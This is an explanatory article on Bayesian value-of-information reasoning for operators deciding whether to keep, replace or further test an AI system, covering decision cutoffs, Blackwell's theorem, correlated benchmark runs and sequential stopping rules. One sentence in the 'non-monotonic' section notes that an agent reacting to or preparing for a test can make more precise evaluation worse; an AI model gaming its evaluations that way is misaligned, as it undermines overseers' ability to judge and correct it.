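# When further evaluation is worth it before keeping, pausing or retiring an AI system

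## The decision to keep, replace or test again

An evaluation of an AI system measures how well or how safely it performs. It may be a benchmark, a trial with human reviewers, or an attempt by experts to provoke harmful behaviour. Operators pay for evaluations mostly because they have a decision to make. If a customer-service system has started to draw complaints, its operator can keep it, replace it, or buy another evaluation before choosing. Another evaluation takes money and time, and sometimes it doesn't change the decision. Bayesian decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, lets the operator estimate what an evaluation is worth before running it. Economists have studied a similar problem in firms deciding whether to retain a manager or hire an applicant, where the person being evaluated wants the job and acts accordingly.

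When a system is in daily use, the decision to keep it, replace it or test it again recurs. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, describe a firm that must judge, day after day, whether its AI agent works, whether to change it, and whether the evidence it already holds is still good. According to *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems in operation, testing and monitoring alone do not determine whether to deploy, restrict, repair or stop a system. *R-BED* calls the missing step the "evidence-to-decision gap".

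Economists call whoever makes the decision the principal, and the person or AI system being evaluated the agent. AI companies use "agent" more narrowly, for software that carries out tasks on its own, but here it also covers a chat model or a credit-scoring formula. Pausing a system means reversibly taking it out of use or stopping its training, while retiring it means ending its use with no plan to bring it back. The replacement value is what the principal expects from the best alternative to keeping the agent, such as a rival product, an older version or no system at all.

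### Updating a belief

The principal cannot directly observe whether the agent is good or bad. Its belief is the probability it assigns to the agent being good, which it should update by Bayes' rule after each test result. Suppose the belief is 0.6, and a good agent passes the available test 80 percent of the time and a bad agent 20 percent of the time. Out of 100 such agents, we would expect 48 of the 60 good ones and 8 of the 40 bad ones to pass. Of the 56 that pass, 48 are good, so a pass raises the belief to 48/56, or about 0.86. Of the 44 that fail, 12 are good, so a failure lowers it to 12/44, or about 0.27.

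The calculation is shorter in odds. The starting odds that the agent is good are 60 to 40, or 1.5. A good agent is four times as likely to pass as a bad one, so a pass multiplies the odds by four, to 6 to 1, which is again a probability of 0.86. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this method to safety tests. In one example, a model answers 520 adversarial prompts without a harmful output, and the test is used to compare two possible harm rates, 1 in 1,000 and half that. The clean result multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77. This is weak evidence against the higher rate, since a factor of 1 would be no evidence.

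### The cutoff

To decide based on a belief, the principal has to put values on the outcomes. Suppose that keeping the agent gives +1 if it is good and −1 if it is bad, and that replacing it gives 0. If the principal believes the agent is good with probability p, keeping it has an expected payoff of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. This is positive when p is above 0.5, so 0.5 is the cutoff below which replacing the agent is better. In the example, the probability is 0.86 after a pass, so the principal keeps the agent. After a failure it is 0.27, and the principal replaces the agent.

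Equal stakes are a special case. Let a safe system bring a benefit b and an unsafe one a loss L, with the replacement value still at zero, and let q be the probability that the system is unsafe. Keeping it gives (1 − q)b − qL on average. This is positive only if

q < b / (b + L).

| Loss from an unsafe system | Highest tolerable probability of "unsafe" | Lowest belief at which to keep it |
|---|---|---|
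| L = b | 50% | 50% |
| L = 10b | 9.1% | 90.9% |
| L = 100b | 0.99% | 99.01% |

Doctors can use the same formula to decide when to treat a patient. In *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, Böttcher and Felder (2025) recommend treatment when no diagnostic test is available and the probability of disease is at least l/(l + b), where b is the gain from treating an ill patient and l is the loss from treating a healthy one. They trace this threshold analysis to papers by Pauker and Kassirer from 1975 and 1980.

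Only the ratio of L to b matters, and an operator may have a rough sense of that ratio without being able to estimate either term alone. But when L is much larger than b, the cutoff is close to b/L, so two people who disagree tenfold about how bad a failure would be also disagree almost tenfold about the probability they can tolerate. More testing won't resolve that disagreement. A good alternative makes the rule stricter. With a replacement value r, the condition becomes q < (b − r)/(b + L). At b = L = 1, an alternative worth 0.5 halves the tolerable probability from 50 to 25 percent.

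### What an evaluation is worth

The value of information is the expected gain from deciding after an evaluation rather than before it, leaving out the evaluation's cost. If the principal believes the agent has a 0.6 probability of being good, it keeps the agent without a test and expects 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.20. With the 80-percent test, it keeps only agents that pass. Out of 100 agents, it keeps 48 good ones and 8 bad ones, for an average of (48 − 8)/100 = 0.40. The test is therefore worth 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20. If a good agent is worth a million dollars and a bad one costs as much, the principal should pay up to $200,000 for the test.

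If the principal instead starts with a belief of 0.9, a pass raises it to 0.97 and a failure lowers it to 0.69, which is still above the cutoff. The principal keeps the agent either way, so the principal's expected payoff is 0.80 with or without the test. The test is therefore worth nothing, even though the principal learns something about the agent. De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, prove that, in general, the value of information is zero exactly when some action that was best beforehand is still best after every result that can occur.

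Even a safety test that looks substantial can have this problem. Suppose L is 100b for an operator who thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a model is "unsafe", meaning that it has the higher of the two harm rates in Kaur's example. A clean run on all 520 prompts, the best possible result, lowers this chance to about 3.9 percent, but it must be below 1 percent according to the table. The operator will withhold the model whatever the result, and should either skip the benchmark or find a much more discriminating one.

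An evaluation can also be worthless because the principal is not free to act on the result. Zhang and Esposito prove that if a firm cannot repair its agent, or has fixed the repair schedule in advance, evaluation has a gross value of zero, regardless of sample size or frequency, and a net value of minus its cost. The same is true if the firm can repair everything at no cost and would do so whatever the evaluation showed. If a contract requires an operator to run a system until December, a test in June does not help it decide whether to keep or replace the system.

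A result that would not change one decision may still inform another. *From More to Better* (2026) recommends giving each evaluation a clear role in decision-making. It distinguishes evaluations that help developers find and fix a weakness from "guardrails", where a rare but damaging failure may be enough to block a launch. A debugging test can be worth running even if its result would not affect the launch decision.

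Most evaluations have a cost, which splits the range of beliefs into three parts. Böttcher and Felder give formulas for the boundaries. With the payoffs above, the 80-percent test has positive value at beliefs between 0.2 and 0.8 if it is free. If it costs 0.1, that range shrinks to 0.3 to 0.7. The principal should then replace the agent without testing below 0.3, test between 0.3 and 0.7, and keep the agent without testing above 0.7. At a cost of 0.3, the test is never worth more than it costs.

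The value of a test also depends on which actions are available, and adding an intermediate option can reduce it. Suppose the belief is 0.5 and a weak test would move it to 0.55 or 0.45 with equal chance. The principal would keep the agent in the first case and replace it in the second, so the test is worth 0.05. Now add the option of restricted use, which gives +0.5 if the agent is good and −0.2 if it is bad. Restricted use is the best choice for beliefs between about 0.29 and 0.62, so the weak test can no longer change the decision and is worth nothing. The principal is better off overall, at 0.15 instead of 0, but has less reason to gather more information. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Making Information More Valuable*, gives a medical example in which a patient with an injured hand can have a cast or no treatment. Adding a conservative treatment can make small amounts of information worthless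 if it becomes the best choice for some beliefs that used to favor a cast and some that used to favor doing nothing. If a new option replaces only one existing action, and only for some beliefs, information is at least as valuable as before.

### Blackwell's theorem

An extra evaluation that costs nothing cannot leave the principal worse off if the agent does not react to the test and the principal chooses the best action after each result. This finding goes back to the statistician David Blackwell. His *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) took up a definition from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, under which one experiment is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, any expected loss attainable with the second is also attainable with the first. Blackwell showed that when there are only two possible states, such as a good or a bad agent, this is true exactly when someone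 could produce the results of the second experiment by adding noise to the results of the first. His *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) removed an earlier restriction to experiments with finitely many outcomes.

The textbook chapter in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) notes that seeing two results is more informative than seeing one of them alone. This applies to adding a new evaluation to an old one, since the principal can always ignore the new result.

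The philosopher's version is Good's theorem, named after I. J. Good, who published a short proof in 1967. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, illustrate it with a one-dollar bet on a racehorse, with the same payoffs of +1, −1 and 0. The bettor gets a free tip from a tipster who may be unreliable, and makes whichever choice has the highest expected payoff given that tip. For each possible tip, that choice has at least as high an expected payoff as any choice fixed in advance, so the average over all tips is at least as high too. The theorem guarantees only expected payoff, because any particular tip may still mislead the bettor.

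Ahmed and Salow also dispute the theorem in cases where observers cannot tell exactly what their evidence was. For example, someone who glances at an unmarked clock with 60 positions can narrow the hand down to three neighbouring ones. If the hand is on an odd number, two of those three are even, so the glance wrongly supports "even". A recorded pass or fail does not raise this problem, though a reviewer's vague impression might.

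For AI systems, the assumption about choosing the best action after each result is more of a problem, because organisations often bind themselves to rules. Iqbal and Rainforth (2026), in *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*, note that Blackwell's guarantee no longer holds when a fixed rule picks the action, such as a regulator's prespecified test or a legal obligation that follows a safety inspection. Suppose the agent is again at a belief of 0.9, and company policy requires staff to replace any agent they think is less than 75 percent likely to be good. Without the 80-percent test, the agent stays and the expected payoff is 0.80. With the test, a failure lowers the belief to 0.69 and the policy forces a replacement, even though keeping the agent would still be better. The expected payoff falls to 0.70. For rules that depend only on the belief, Iqbal and Rainforth show that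 more information never hurts if and only if the rule's expected loss is a concave function of the belief, meaning that spreading the belief out can never raise the average loss. The company's policy fails that condition at 0.75. Moving the threshold to 0.5 makes the free test harmless again.

### Three meanings of "non-monotonic"

Writers on this subject sometimes call the value of evaluation non-monotonic, and they may have any of three claims in mind.

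The marginal value of an evaluation is what it adds to the total value of information, and it can rise before it falls. Radner and Stiglitz observed in 1984 that the first small amount of information may be worth nothing, because it does not move the principal's belief far enough to change the action. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) shows that this depends on how the amount of information is measured. If it is measured by how far it moves beliefs on average, and the principal can pick the most useful information of a given amount, even the first small amount has positive marginal value. Principals who buy standard tests usually cannot choose their information this way, and the early evaluations with a noisy pass-or-fail test can add exactly zero. The total value still never falls, which is consistent with Blackwell.

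The same test is worth most when the starting belief is at the cutoff, and less on either side. For the 80-percent test, the value is 0.30 at a belief of 0.5, 0.20 at 0.6 and zero at 0.8. Böttcher and Felder find this peak for medical tests in general. De Lara and Gossner find it for a person deciding whether to buy insurance, who gains most from a little information about the risk when buying and not buying look equally good.

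The last claim is that a more precise free test can lower the total value and leave the principal with worse agents. This can happen even if the principal responds to every result in the best possible way, provided that the agent reacts to the test, for instance by preparing for it. Such a reaction violates the assumption, stated by Ahmed and Salow, that making the observation does not affect anything on which the payoff depends.

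## A noisy pass-or-fail test: why the first evaluations can be worth nothing

The 80-percent test could change the principal's decision by itself, but many evaluations are noisier. Suppose an operator believes with probability 0.7 that its customer-service agent is good, and can pay a reviewer to grade a randomly chosen conversation. Good agents pass 60 percent of the time and bad agents 40 percent, so the test is 60 percent accurate. The payoffs are as before: +1 for keeping a good agent, −1 for keeping a bad one, and 0 for replacing it. Without testing, the operator keeps the agent and expects 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.40. If it knew whether the agent was good, it would keep only a good one and expect 0.70. Perfect information is therefore worth 0.30, and no amount of testing can be worth more.

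### From one test to seven

The starting odds that the agent is good are 7 to 3, or 2.33. Each pass multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. One failure lowers the odds to 1.56, a probability of 0.61 that the agent is good. A second lowers them to 1.04, a probability of 0.509. That is still above the cutoff of 0.5, so the operator keeps the agent even after two failures. One or two tests are therefore worth nothing, because no result would change the decision.

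A third failure in a row lowers the odds to 0.69 and the belief to 0.41, so the operator replaces the agent. Every other result of three tests leaves the belief at 0.61 or higher, so the value of the batch comes entirely from the case of three failures. A bad agent fails all three tests with probability 0.6³ = 0.216. Since the agent is bad with probability 0.3, the operator avoids a loss of 1 with probability 0.3 × 0.216 = 0.0648. A good agent fails all three with probability 0.4³ = 0.064, so the operator gives up a gain of 1 with probability 0.7 × 0.064 = 0.0448. The value of three tests is the difference, 0.020.

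The same calculation works for larger batches. The operator replaces the agent whenever failures outnumber passes by at least three.

| Tests | Replace the agent after | Value | Added by the last test | Value minus cost, at 0.005 per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | never | 0 | 0 | −0.005 |
| 2 | never | 0 | 0 | −0.010 |
| 3 | 3 failures | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.005 |
| 4 | 4 failures | 0.021 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
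| 5 | 4 or more failures | 0.040 | 0.019 | 0.015 |
| 6 | 5 or more failures | 0.041 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| 7 | 5 or more failures | 0.059 | 0.017 | 0.024 |

The fourth test adds so little because it matters only if the agent failed the first three. A pass then brings the belief back to 0.509, where keeping the agent is less than 0.02 better than replacing it.

At a price of 0.005 per test, an operator who asks only whether the next test pays for itself never begins, because the first test costs 0.005 and adds nothing. An operator who somehow got to three tests would stop there by the same reasoning, since the fourth adds 0.001. Both would miss the 0.024 available from seven tests. The best batch is larger still, at 19 tests, with a net value of 0.043. (These figures assume that the operator pays for the whole batch in advance. Stopping part-way when the results are already clear would save some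 of the cost.)

Demand for such tests also drops abruptly to zero as the price rises. At a price of 0.0083 the operator would buy a batch of nine, and at 0.0084 it would buy none. *The Demand for Information* (Keppo, Moscarini and Smith, 2005) derives this pattern for a principal who faces two possible states and measures information by sample size. In the paper's model, the marginal value of information starts at zero, rises to a peak and then falls, and a principal who buys any information spends on average more than 2.5 percent of the payoff stakes. These results are exact for a signal observed continuously and approximately true for weak separate signals, like the 60-percent test.

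The initial zeros are a poor guide to the value of very large batches. *The Law of Large Demand for Information* (Moscarini and Smith, 2002) shows that the gap between the value of n independent tests and the value of perfect information eventually shrinks exponentially, at a rate that depends only on the test. For a pass-or-fail test with accuracy q, each extra test in the long run multiplies the gap by about 2√(q(1 − q)). This factor is 0.98 for the 60-percent test and 0.80 for the 80-percent test, so in large batches one 80-percent test shrinks the gap about as much as eleven 60-percent tests. The values are already close in this example, where one 80-percent test is worth 0.10 and eleven 60-percent tests are worth 0.090. Moscarini and Smith also prove that the marginal value eventually falls with every additional test. Their proof excludes evidence that comes in equal steps, as a pass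 or a failure does, so it doesn't rule out the zigzag in the table.

### How the value depends on the starting belief

Let p be the starting belief and q the accuracy of a single test, and suppose p is at least 0.5. Without the test, the operator keeps the agent and expects 2p − 1. If it keeps the agent only after a pass, it expects pq − (1 − p)(1 − q), which simplifies to p + q − 1. The test is worth the difference, q − p, or zero if that is negative, because the operator then does better to ignore the result. If p is below 0.5, the operator would replace the agent without the test, and the same reasoning gives p − (1 − q).

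So one test has value only for beliefs between 1 − q and q, and its value is highest, at q − 0.5, when the belief is 0.5. For the 60-percent test, the useful range is 0.4 to 0.6. Running tests in batches widens the range. A batch of three has value for beliefs between 0.23 and 0.77, and a batch of seven for beliefs between 0.06 and 0.94.

| Starting belief | One test | Three tests | Seven tests | Perfect information |
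|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.148 | 0.210 | 0.500 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.048 | 0.110 | 0.400 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.020 | 0.059 | 0.300 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.017 | 0.200 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.100 |

(Values below 0.5 mirror those above it, so a belief of 0.3 gives the same row as 0.7.)

To find the smallest useful batch, an operator only has to count how many failures in a row would bring its belief below the cutoff. On the 60-percent test, it takes three failures from a starting belief of 0.7, six from 0.9, and twelve from 0.99. If the budget covers fewer tests than that, the operator should spend nothing on them.

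### The Radner–Stiglitz result

Radner and Stiglitz argued in 1984 that the first units of information are often worthless. They represented the amount of information by a number θ, where θ = 0 means that the results are unrelated to the state of the world. Under their conditions, the marginal value of information is zero at θ = 0. If some amount of information is useful, the marginal value must then rise somewhere, which makes the value of information "nonconcave".

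Chade and Schlee set out the two conditions in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, a 2001 working paper published in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 2002. First, the probability of each result in each state must change smoothly with θ at zero. Second, some best way of responding to results must change continuously as θ approaches zero, where it becomes the same action after every result. Radner and Stiglitz also assumed finitely many states and possible results.

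In rough outline, a little information makes some results slightly more probable in a given state and others slightly less probable, but the probabilities still sum to one. If the principal takes the same action after every result, these changes cancel out and the expected payoff stays the same. The principal can gain only by acting differently after different results. When information is scarce, its best actions barely differ from one result to the next, so the gain is small even relative to θ.

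The pass-or-fail example fits if the test's accuracy is ½ + θ, so that θ = 0 is a coin flip. At a belief of 0.7, one test is worth nothing until θ reaches 0.2, and beyond that its value rises one for one with θ. But at a belief of 0.5, the test is worth θ, however small θ is. Chade and Schlee use a similar case as a counterexample. A principal who is exactly indifferent switches action on the slightest evidence, which violates the second condition.

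Some decisions are more gradual than keeping or replacing an agent, such as choosing what share of conversations to give it. De Lara and Gossner compare three cases using a small signal that moves the principal's belief up or down by ε with equal chance. The signal is worth nothing if one action is clearly best. Its value is proportional to ε if the principal is indifferent between two actions, and to ε² if the best action changes smoothly with the belief. In the last case, halving ε cuts the value to a quarter.

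Chade and Schlee extended the theorem to infinitely many states and results, and showed how strong its assumptions are. Several of their counterexamples involve information that arrives too quickly for the theorem to hold. In one, a certain result can occur in only one of the two states, with a probability that grows with θ. That result reveals which state is true however small θ is, so the first small amount of information has positive value. For the customer-service operator, this would be a test that catches a bad agent with probability θ and never fails a good one. At a belief of 0.7, the test is worth 0.3θ.

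*A Tight Sufficient Condition for Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (De Lara and Gilotte, 2007) gives a condition that depends on the information alone. If the average distance between the starting belief and the updated belief shrinks faster than θ as θ goes to zero, the marginal value is zero for every principal, whatever its payoffs. If it doesn't, then under general assumptions the marginal value is positive for some set of payoffs. With accuracy ½ + θ and a belief of 0.7, the average distance is 0.84θ, which shrinks in proportion to θ and so fails the condition. The 60-percent test is therefore worthless to this operator only because 0.7 is too far from its cutoff. The same test would have value for a colleague with the same belief and a cutoff of 0.7.

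The kind of evidence an evaluation produces matters as much as the amount. De Lara and Gossner calculate the marginal value of a very short period of observation for two kinds of evidence. The first is a noisy continuous measurement, such as a running average of customer ratings. The second is a count of rare events, such as serious incidents, that happen more often in one state than in the other.

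| The principal's position | Noisy continuous measurement | Rare events |
|---|---|---|
| One action clearly best | zero | positive if a single event would change the decision, otherwise zero |
| Undecided between two actions | infinite | positive |
| Best action changes smoothly with belief | positive | positive |

("Infinite" means that the value rises with the square root of time, so its slope at zero has no upper limit.)

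Suppose the operator replaces the reviewer's test with a search for serious breaches, and one search finds a breach in 5 percent of bad agents and 0.5 percent of good ones. The search misses 95 percent of bad agents, but finding a breach lowers the operator's belief that the agent is good from 0.7 to 0.19, so the operator would act on it. The search is worth 0.3 × 0.05 − 0.7 × 0.005 = 0.0115, more than twice the 0.005 that a test costs in the example.

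### Whether the units matter

Radner and Stiglitz noted that the marginal productivity of information depends on how one measures its quantity, so one could object that "a small amount of information" has no fixed meaning. Chade and Schlee answer part of this objection. If the marginal value starts at zero while the marginal cost is positive, net value falls before it can rise, and it does so under any change of units that preserves the order of the quantities. The first small purchases will therefore lose money whether an operator counts graded conversations or hours of a reviewer's time.

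Whitmeyer measures the quantity of evaluation by how far it moves beliefs, and also lets the principal pick the most useful evaluation of each quantity. The value is then concave, and there are no worthless first units. The two tests above show why. Measured by the average squared change in belief, the search for breaches contains less information (0.0049) than the 60-percent test (0.0071). Yet the search is worth 0.0115 and the 60-percent test is worth nothing, because the search leaves the belief almost unchanged most of the time but occasionally moves it a long way, past the cutoff.

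Whitmeyer also considers the opposite case, in which the principal gets the least useful evaluation of each quantity. With finitely many actions, the first small amounts are then worthless at any belief that is not exactly on a cutoff. Whether early evaluations are worthless in practice therefore depends largely on who designs them. An operator that can commission its own tests should look for results that are rare and decisive, while one that has to use a standard benchmark may find the first runs worthless.

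Chade and Schlee call their sufficient conditions strong and show that weakening them is difficult, but they also doubt that any general theorem will guarantee diminishing returns. Economists had often avoided the problem by counting independent measurements with normally distributed errors. Even with that approach, the value rises ever faster with the number of measurements in one of Chade and Schlee's examples.

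### When one test makes another more useful

Two tests are complements if carrying out one raises the expected value of the other, and substitutes if it lowers it. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *All Substitution Is Local*, show that whether a given pair of tests are complements or substitutes depends on the decision-maker's belief before testing. If no result of the first test would move that belief across a cutoff and change the decision, the second test is worth at least as much after the first as before it, so the two can't be substitutes.

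If the first test is worth nothing by itself, the second test adds the full value of the pair. The pair is worth at least as much as the second test alone, because the principal can ignore the first. So the second test adds at least as much value after the first as it would alone.

If the operator starts with a belief of 0.7, the belief after two tests can only be 0.84, 0.70 or 0.509. All three are above the cutoff, so the two tests alone cannot change the decision. A third test would also be worth nothing by itself, but it is worth 0.020 on average after the first two, so it and that pair are complements. If the operator starts at 0.5, the first test is worth 0.10 and settles the decision, because a second test could at most bring the belief back to 0.5. The second test is therefore worth nothing after the first, although it would be worth 0.10 by itself, so the two tests are substitutes.

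Shah and colleagues show that crossing a cutoff doesn't always make tests substitutes. Their example has three states and three actions. One can read it as an agent that has fault A, fault B or no fault, and an operator who can repair A, repair B or leave the agent alone. The right repair is worth 12, the wrong one 0 and a needless one 3. Leaving a faulty agent alone is worth 3, and leaving a sound one alone is worth 9. One test looks for fault A and the other for fault B, and each is right three quarters of the time.

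| Probability of A, B, no fault | Value of the A test | Value of the B test alone | Value of the B test after the A test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/11, 2/11, 8/11 | 0 | 0.068 | 0.085 |
| 1/4, 1/6, 7/12 | 0.688 | 0.063 | 0.141 |
| 5/12, 5/12, 1/6 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.094 |

In the first row, the A test can't change the decision, but its result usually lowers the probability of fault A and leaves a question that the B test is suited to resolve. In the second row, the A test can change the decision, and it still more than doubles the value of the B test because the tests inform separate choices, whether to repair A and whether to repair B. In the third row, the operator is undecided between the two repairs, and either test can settle that choice, so a second test adds little.

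This is a reason to value a set of evaluations as a whole, because the A test in the first row looks clearly worth skipping when judged separately. Shah and colleagues connect their result to the "learning traps" that Liang and Mu described in 2020, in which a community stops consulting a useful source too early because its next contribution looks small.

### Repeated runs of one benchmark

The values of one to seven tests all assume independent errors, meaning that once we know whether the agent is good or bad, one result doesn't help predict the next. Repeated runs of the same benchmark often violate this assumption. If the answer key contains a mistake, the benchmark marks the same correct answer wrong on every run. In the extreme case, every run repeats the first result, so a thousand runs are worth the same as one, which is zero at a belief of 0.7.

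A less extreme case has two layers of error. Suppose the benchmark has a built-in verdict on each agent, which is right with probability a, and each run reports that verdict correctly with probability r. A single run is right with probability ar + (1 − a)(1 − r). If a is 0.75 and r is 0.70, this is 0.60, so a single run is as accurate as the original test. But three runs are worth 0.005 instead of 0.020. Even with unlimited runs, the operator learns only the verdict, so the value cannot exceed 0.75 − 0.70 = 0.05, compared with 0.30 for independent tests.

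For a given accuracy per run, more consistent runs make the result worse, because more of the error is built into the benchmark, so consistency alone is not a sign of quality. With r at 0.80 and a at two thirds, a single run is still right 60 percent of the time, but the verdict is now less accurate than the operator's starting belief, so no number of runs is worth anything.

Moscarini and Smith note that their results still apply to repeated experiments whose order doesn't matter, if one redefines the state. For a benchmark, the redefined state is the agent's long-run pass rate. With enough runs, the operator can estimate that rate as precisely as they like, but they can't learn from more runs whether an agent with that pass rate is good.

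An operator that overlooks the correlation can lose more than the money it spends on the runs. After three failures, it would compute a belief of 0.41, as if the runs were independent, and replace the agent. In the last case, the correct belief is 0.54, so it should keep the agent. Even if the runs are free, following the mistaken rule lowers the expected payoff by 0.020, which is exactly how much the operator thought it would gain.

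Adding a second benchmark whose flaws are unrelated to the first's is more useful than running the first one more times. Suppose each benchmark gives the right verdict two thirds of the time, and the operator runs each often enough to learn its verdict. At a belief of 0.7, neither benchmark is worth anything alone. But if both verdicts are negative, the belief falls to 0.37 and the operator replaces the agent, which makes the pair worth 0.056.

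## When to stop testing: sequential rules and the UK AI Security Institute's tool

An operator who buys seven of the 60-percent tests as a batch, at 0.005 each, gains 0.024 after costs. It replaces the agent only if there are five or more failures, so after three passes the remaining tests can't change the decision. If it runs the tests one at a time and stops at the third pass or the fifth failure, it makes the same decisions with an average of 5.0 tests and gains 0.033. A rule set in advance for when to stop testing and decide is called a stopping rule. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, credits the statistician Abraham Wald with pioneering sequential methods for quality control in the 1940s.

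### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

Wald's test chooses between two hypotheses. Suppose the operator would keep an agent that fails 1 percent of conversations and replace one that fails 5 percent. It accepts a 5 percent risk of replacing a 1-percent agent (α) and a 5 percent risk of keeping a 5-percent agent (β). The test then works as follows:

1. Start with a likelihood ratio of 1.
2. After each conversation, multiply the ratio by the probability of that result at a 5 percent failure rate, divided by its probability at 1 percent. A failure multiplies it by 0.05/0.01 = 5, and a pass by 0.95/0.99 ≈ 0.96.
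3. Replace the agent if the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α = 19. Keep it if the ratio falls to β/(1 − α) = 1/19. Otherwise, test another conversation.

Adding logarithms is easier than multiplying ratios. Each failure adds 1.61 to the log ratio and each pass subtracts 0.041. The operator replaces the agent if the total reaches +2.94 and keeps it if the total reaches −2.94, so 72 passes in a row are enough to keep it. Two failures add 3.22, which is enough to replace the agent if both come within the first eight conversations. If the second failure comes later, the passes keep the total below the upper bound, and the operator needs at least a third failure to replace the agent. One failure cancels about 39 passes, so an agent that fails once needs 111 passes to be kept.

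A conventional test with a fixed sample would need 181 conversations to keep both risks within 5 percent, and five or more failures would mean replacing the agent. Wald's test usually finishes much sooner.

| True failure rate | Average number of conversations | Probability of keeping the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 113 | 97% |
| 2.5% | 158 | 54% |
| 5% | 79 | 5% |

(The risk of wrongly replacing a 1-percent agent is 3 percent instead of 5 because a failure usually carries the log ratio well past the upper bound.)

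At a failure rate of 2.5 percent, neither hypothesis is true and the log ratio has no tendency to rise or fall. The test therefore takes longest at this rate and is about equally likely to accept either hypothesis. It also has no maximum length, so an operator with a limited budget has to set one.

The operator can also use the ratio to update their belief about the agent. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, a ratio of 19 means a 95 percent probability that this is a 5-percent agent. The operator can therefore set the bounds according to the stakes. If a bad agent costs 100 times what a good one brings in, the cutoff is about 99 percent, and reaching it from even odds takes 112 passes in a row.

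### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

An ordinary significance test assumes that the sample size doesn't depend on the results. The p-value here is the probability of seeing at least as many failures as the operator saw if the agent fails 1 percent of conversations. Suppose the operator replaces the agent if the p-value is below 5 percent. If the operator checks the results only once, after 181 conversations, it will wrongly replace an agent with a 1 percent failure rate 3.6 percent of the time.

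Now suppose it recalculates after every conversation and replaces the agent at the first significant result. One failure in the first five conversations is enough, or two in the first 35, or three in the first 82. Over 181 conversations, the operator has a 13.5 percent chance of wrongly replacing an agent whose true failure rate is 1 percent, and the risk keeps growing if it continues testing. Each calculation would be correct if the operator had planned to stop at that point, but checking after every conversation creates many opportunities to replace the agent because of a run of bad luck.

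Cho and Sun (2026), in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, prove a general version. If each look has at least a probability c of giving a false alarm, whatever the earlier results, then the chance of at least one false alarm in T looks is at least 1 − e^(−cT). If c is 5 percent, the chance over ten looks is at least 39 percent. In the example, the risk grows more slowly because successive looks share most of their data.

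An e-process avoids the problem. It is a running measure of the evidence against a hypothesis that starts at 1, never becomes negative and, if the hypothesis is true, has no tendency to rise. Wald's ratio has this property. If the agent really fails 1 percent of the time, the next conversation multiplies the ratio by 5 with probability 0.01 and by 0.95/0.99 with probability 0.99, so the average multiplier is exactly 1. The ratio behaves like the money of someone betting at fair odds, who may win for a while but can't expect to make a profit.

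Under Ville's inequality, from the 1930s, the probability that an e-process *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α if the hypothesis is true. An operator who replaces the agent only when the e-process reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, however often they check. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), an audit method for models that read price charts, uses such a rule and notes that it is still valid if testing stops because "the budget ran out". *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to benchmark scores, with intervals that keep their guaranteed coverage whenever the evaluator stops.

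A principal who applies Bayes' rule doesn't need to adjust its belief for having checked the results repeatedly. Pilditch cites the Stopping Rule Principle, under which a Bayesian conclusion depends only on the starting belief and the data. Two failures in eight conversations therefore change the belief by the same amount whether the operator planned eight conversations or stopped because the failures were alarming. But the conclusion still relies on a sensible starting belief. An e-process limits false alarms for any starting belief, which matters when the operator has to justify its decision to people who don't share its starting belief.

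### An e-process in a coding system

Cho and Sun apply the method to AI systems that write a program, test it and revise it. After each attempt, the system must decide whether to release the program or try again. After many attempts, a wrong program may score well by luck, so waiting for a high score is another case of checking results repeatedly.

The method first collects wrong programs that scored well, then compares each new score with this pool. If k of the pool's n scores are at least as high as the new one, the p-value is (k + 1)/(n + 1). The method converts each p-value into a factor, which is large when the p-value is small, and multiplies the factors. It releases the current program once the product reaches 1/α.

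Cho and Sun tested this on MBPP+, a set of Python exercises, by having Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct attempt each task ten times. The release rule used the results of 30 tests per program, while 70 hidden tests determined whether the program was correct. The model produced at least one correct program on 148 of the final tasks. It produced none on the other 30, so releasing any program for those was a mistake.

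| Release rule | Releases on the 30 unsolved tasks | Releases on the 148 solved tasks | Average attempt at release, solved tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model is confident | 23 | 116 | 2.0 |
| Score is high and stable | 7 | 138 | 2.5 |
| One p-value below 0.20 | 2 | 147 | 1.4 |
| One p-value below 0.10 | 0 | 0 | – |
| E-process, α = 0.20 | 1 | 119 | 4.3 |
| E-process, α = 0.10 | 0 | 114 | 6.3 |

The rule that requires a single p-value below 0.10 never releases anything. Of the 170 wrong programs in the pool, 24 had perfect scores, so even a perfect score gives a p-value of 25/171, or 0.146. The e-process can combine the evidence from several such scores. On one task, the model wrote a correct program at the second attempt and kept producing correct ones, and the e-process released the program at the seventh attempt.

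The drawbacks are delay and the 34 solved tasks on which the stricter e-process released nothing. Its lack of errors on the unsolved tasks is also weaker evidence than it looks, since a rule with a true error rate of 9.5 percent would make no mistakes on 30 tasks about 5 percent of the time. The guarantee assumes that on tasks the system can't solve, its scores are no more impressive than those in the pool. Cho and Sun show that small violations of this assumption compound with every attempt, so the pool needs rebuilding when the model or the tasks change.

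### The UK AI Security Institute's optstop

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has released a free tool called optstop that stops evaluations early. According to AISI's *Optimal stopping*, some evaluations of the most advanced models now require hundreds of millions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Evaluators usually decide beforehand how many times to run each task, so they may spend much of their budget measuring scores they already know well.

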